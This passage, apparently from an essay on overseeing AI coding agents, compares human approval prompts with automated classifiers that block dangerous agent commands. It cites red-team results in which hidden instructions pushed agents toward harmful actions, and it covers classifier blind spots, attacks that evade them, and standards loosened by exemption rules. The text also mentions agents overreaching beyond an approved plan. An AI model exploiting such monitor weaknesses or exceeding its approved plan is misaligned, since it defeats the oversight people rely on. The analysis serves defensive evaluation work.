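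Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which an agent can misread the goal when it makes the plan and then depart from the plan when it meets an error. They recommend deliberately making the user stop and inspect the work at certain points, and say the hard part is deciding where to put those points. A sensible place would be just before the agent does something the approved plan didn't include.

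Moving decisions to the start may also have a drawback, since the people in Yan's experiment who set general rules in advance blocked less of the agent's overreach. Approving a specific plan may work better, because the person can see what they are agreeing to.

### Automated review

An automated reviewer removes the problem of fading attention. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and it blocked them at the same rate late in a session as early on. This is the only remedy anyone has compared on a large scale with human approvers of an agent's commands. However, the study did not measure how well people judge the prompts that the classifier still leaves to them.

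Outside tests also suggest that automated review helps. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each. Each attack used hidden instructions to try to make an agent do something harmful. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 6% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's classifier, but that is little evidence that the classifier helps, because fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

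In Anthropic's study, the testers had refused 15% of the 937 commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so adding a person as a second check would catch less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

A classifier also repeats its mistakes. If an attacker sends the same command to 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one refuses is about 92%, and that person can warn the others. If 50 users rely on the same classifier, a command that gets past it once will probably get past it nearly every time.

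Outside testers can find such blind spots. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Testing only the earlier failures would not have revealed these new misses.

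The people who run a classifier can still let its standard drift. They will hear from users more often about harmless commands it blocked than about harmful ones it allowed, because users notice when their work stops. If they loosen the classifier slightly in each release and compare each version only with the one before, their reference point moves, as a human reviewer's can. Users can also loosen it by adding rules that exempt certain commands, although Anthropic's automated mode ignores rules broad enough to let any code run.

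This kind of drift is easier to detect than drift in a person. Developers can rerun old versions of a classifier, but they can't retest a programmer's judgment as it was at the first prompt of the day. If developers also keep a fixed set of test commands, with verdicts agreed at the start, they can check every new version against the original standard as well as the last release. The set needs borderline commands as well as blatant ones, and someone other than the people who want fewer interruptions should decide when its verdicts may change.
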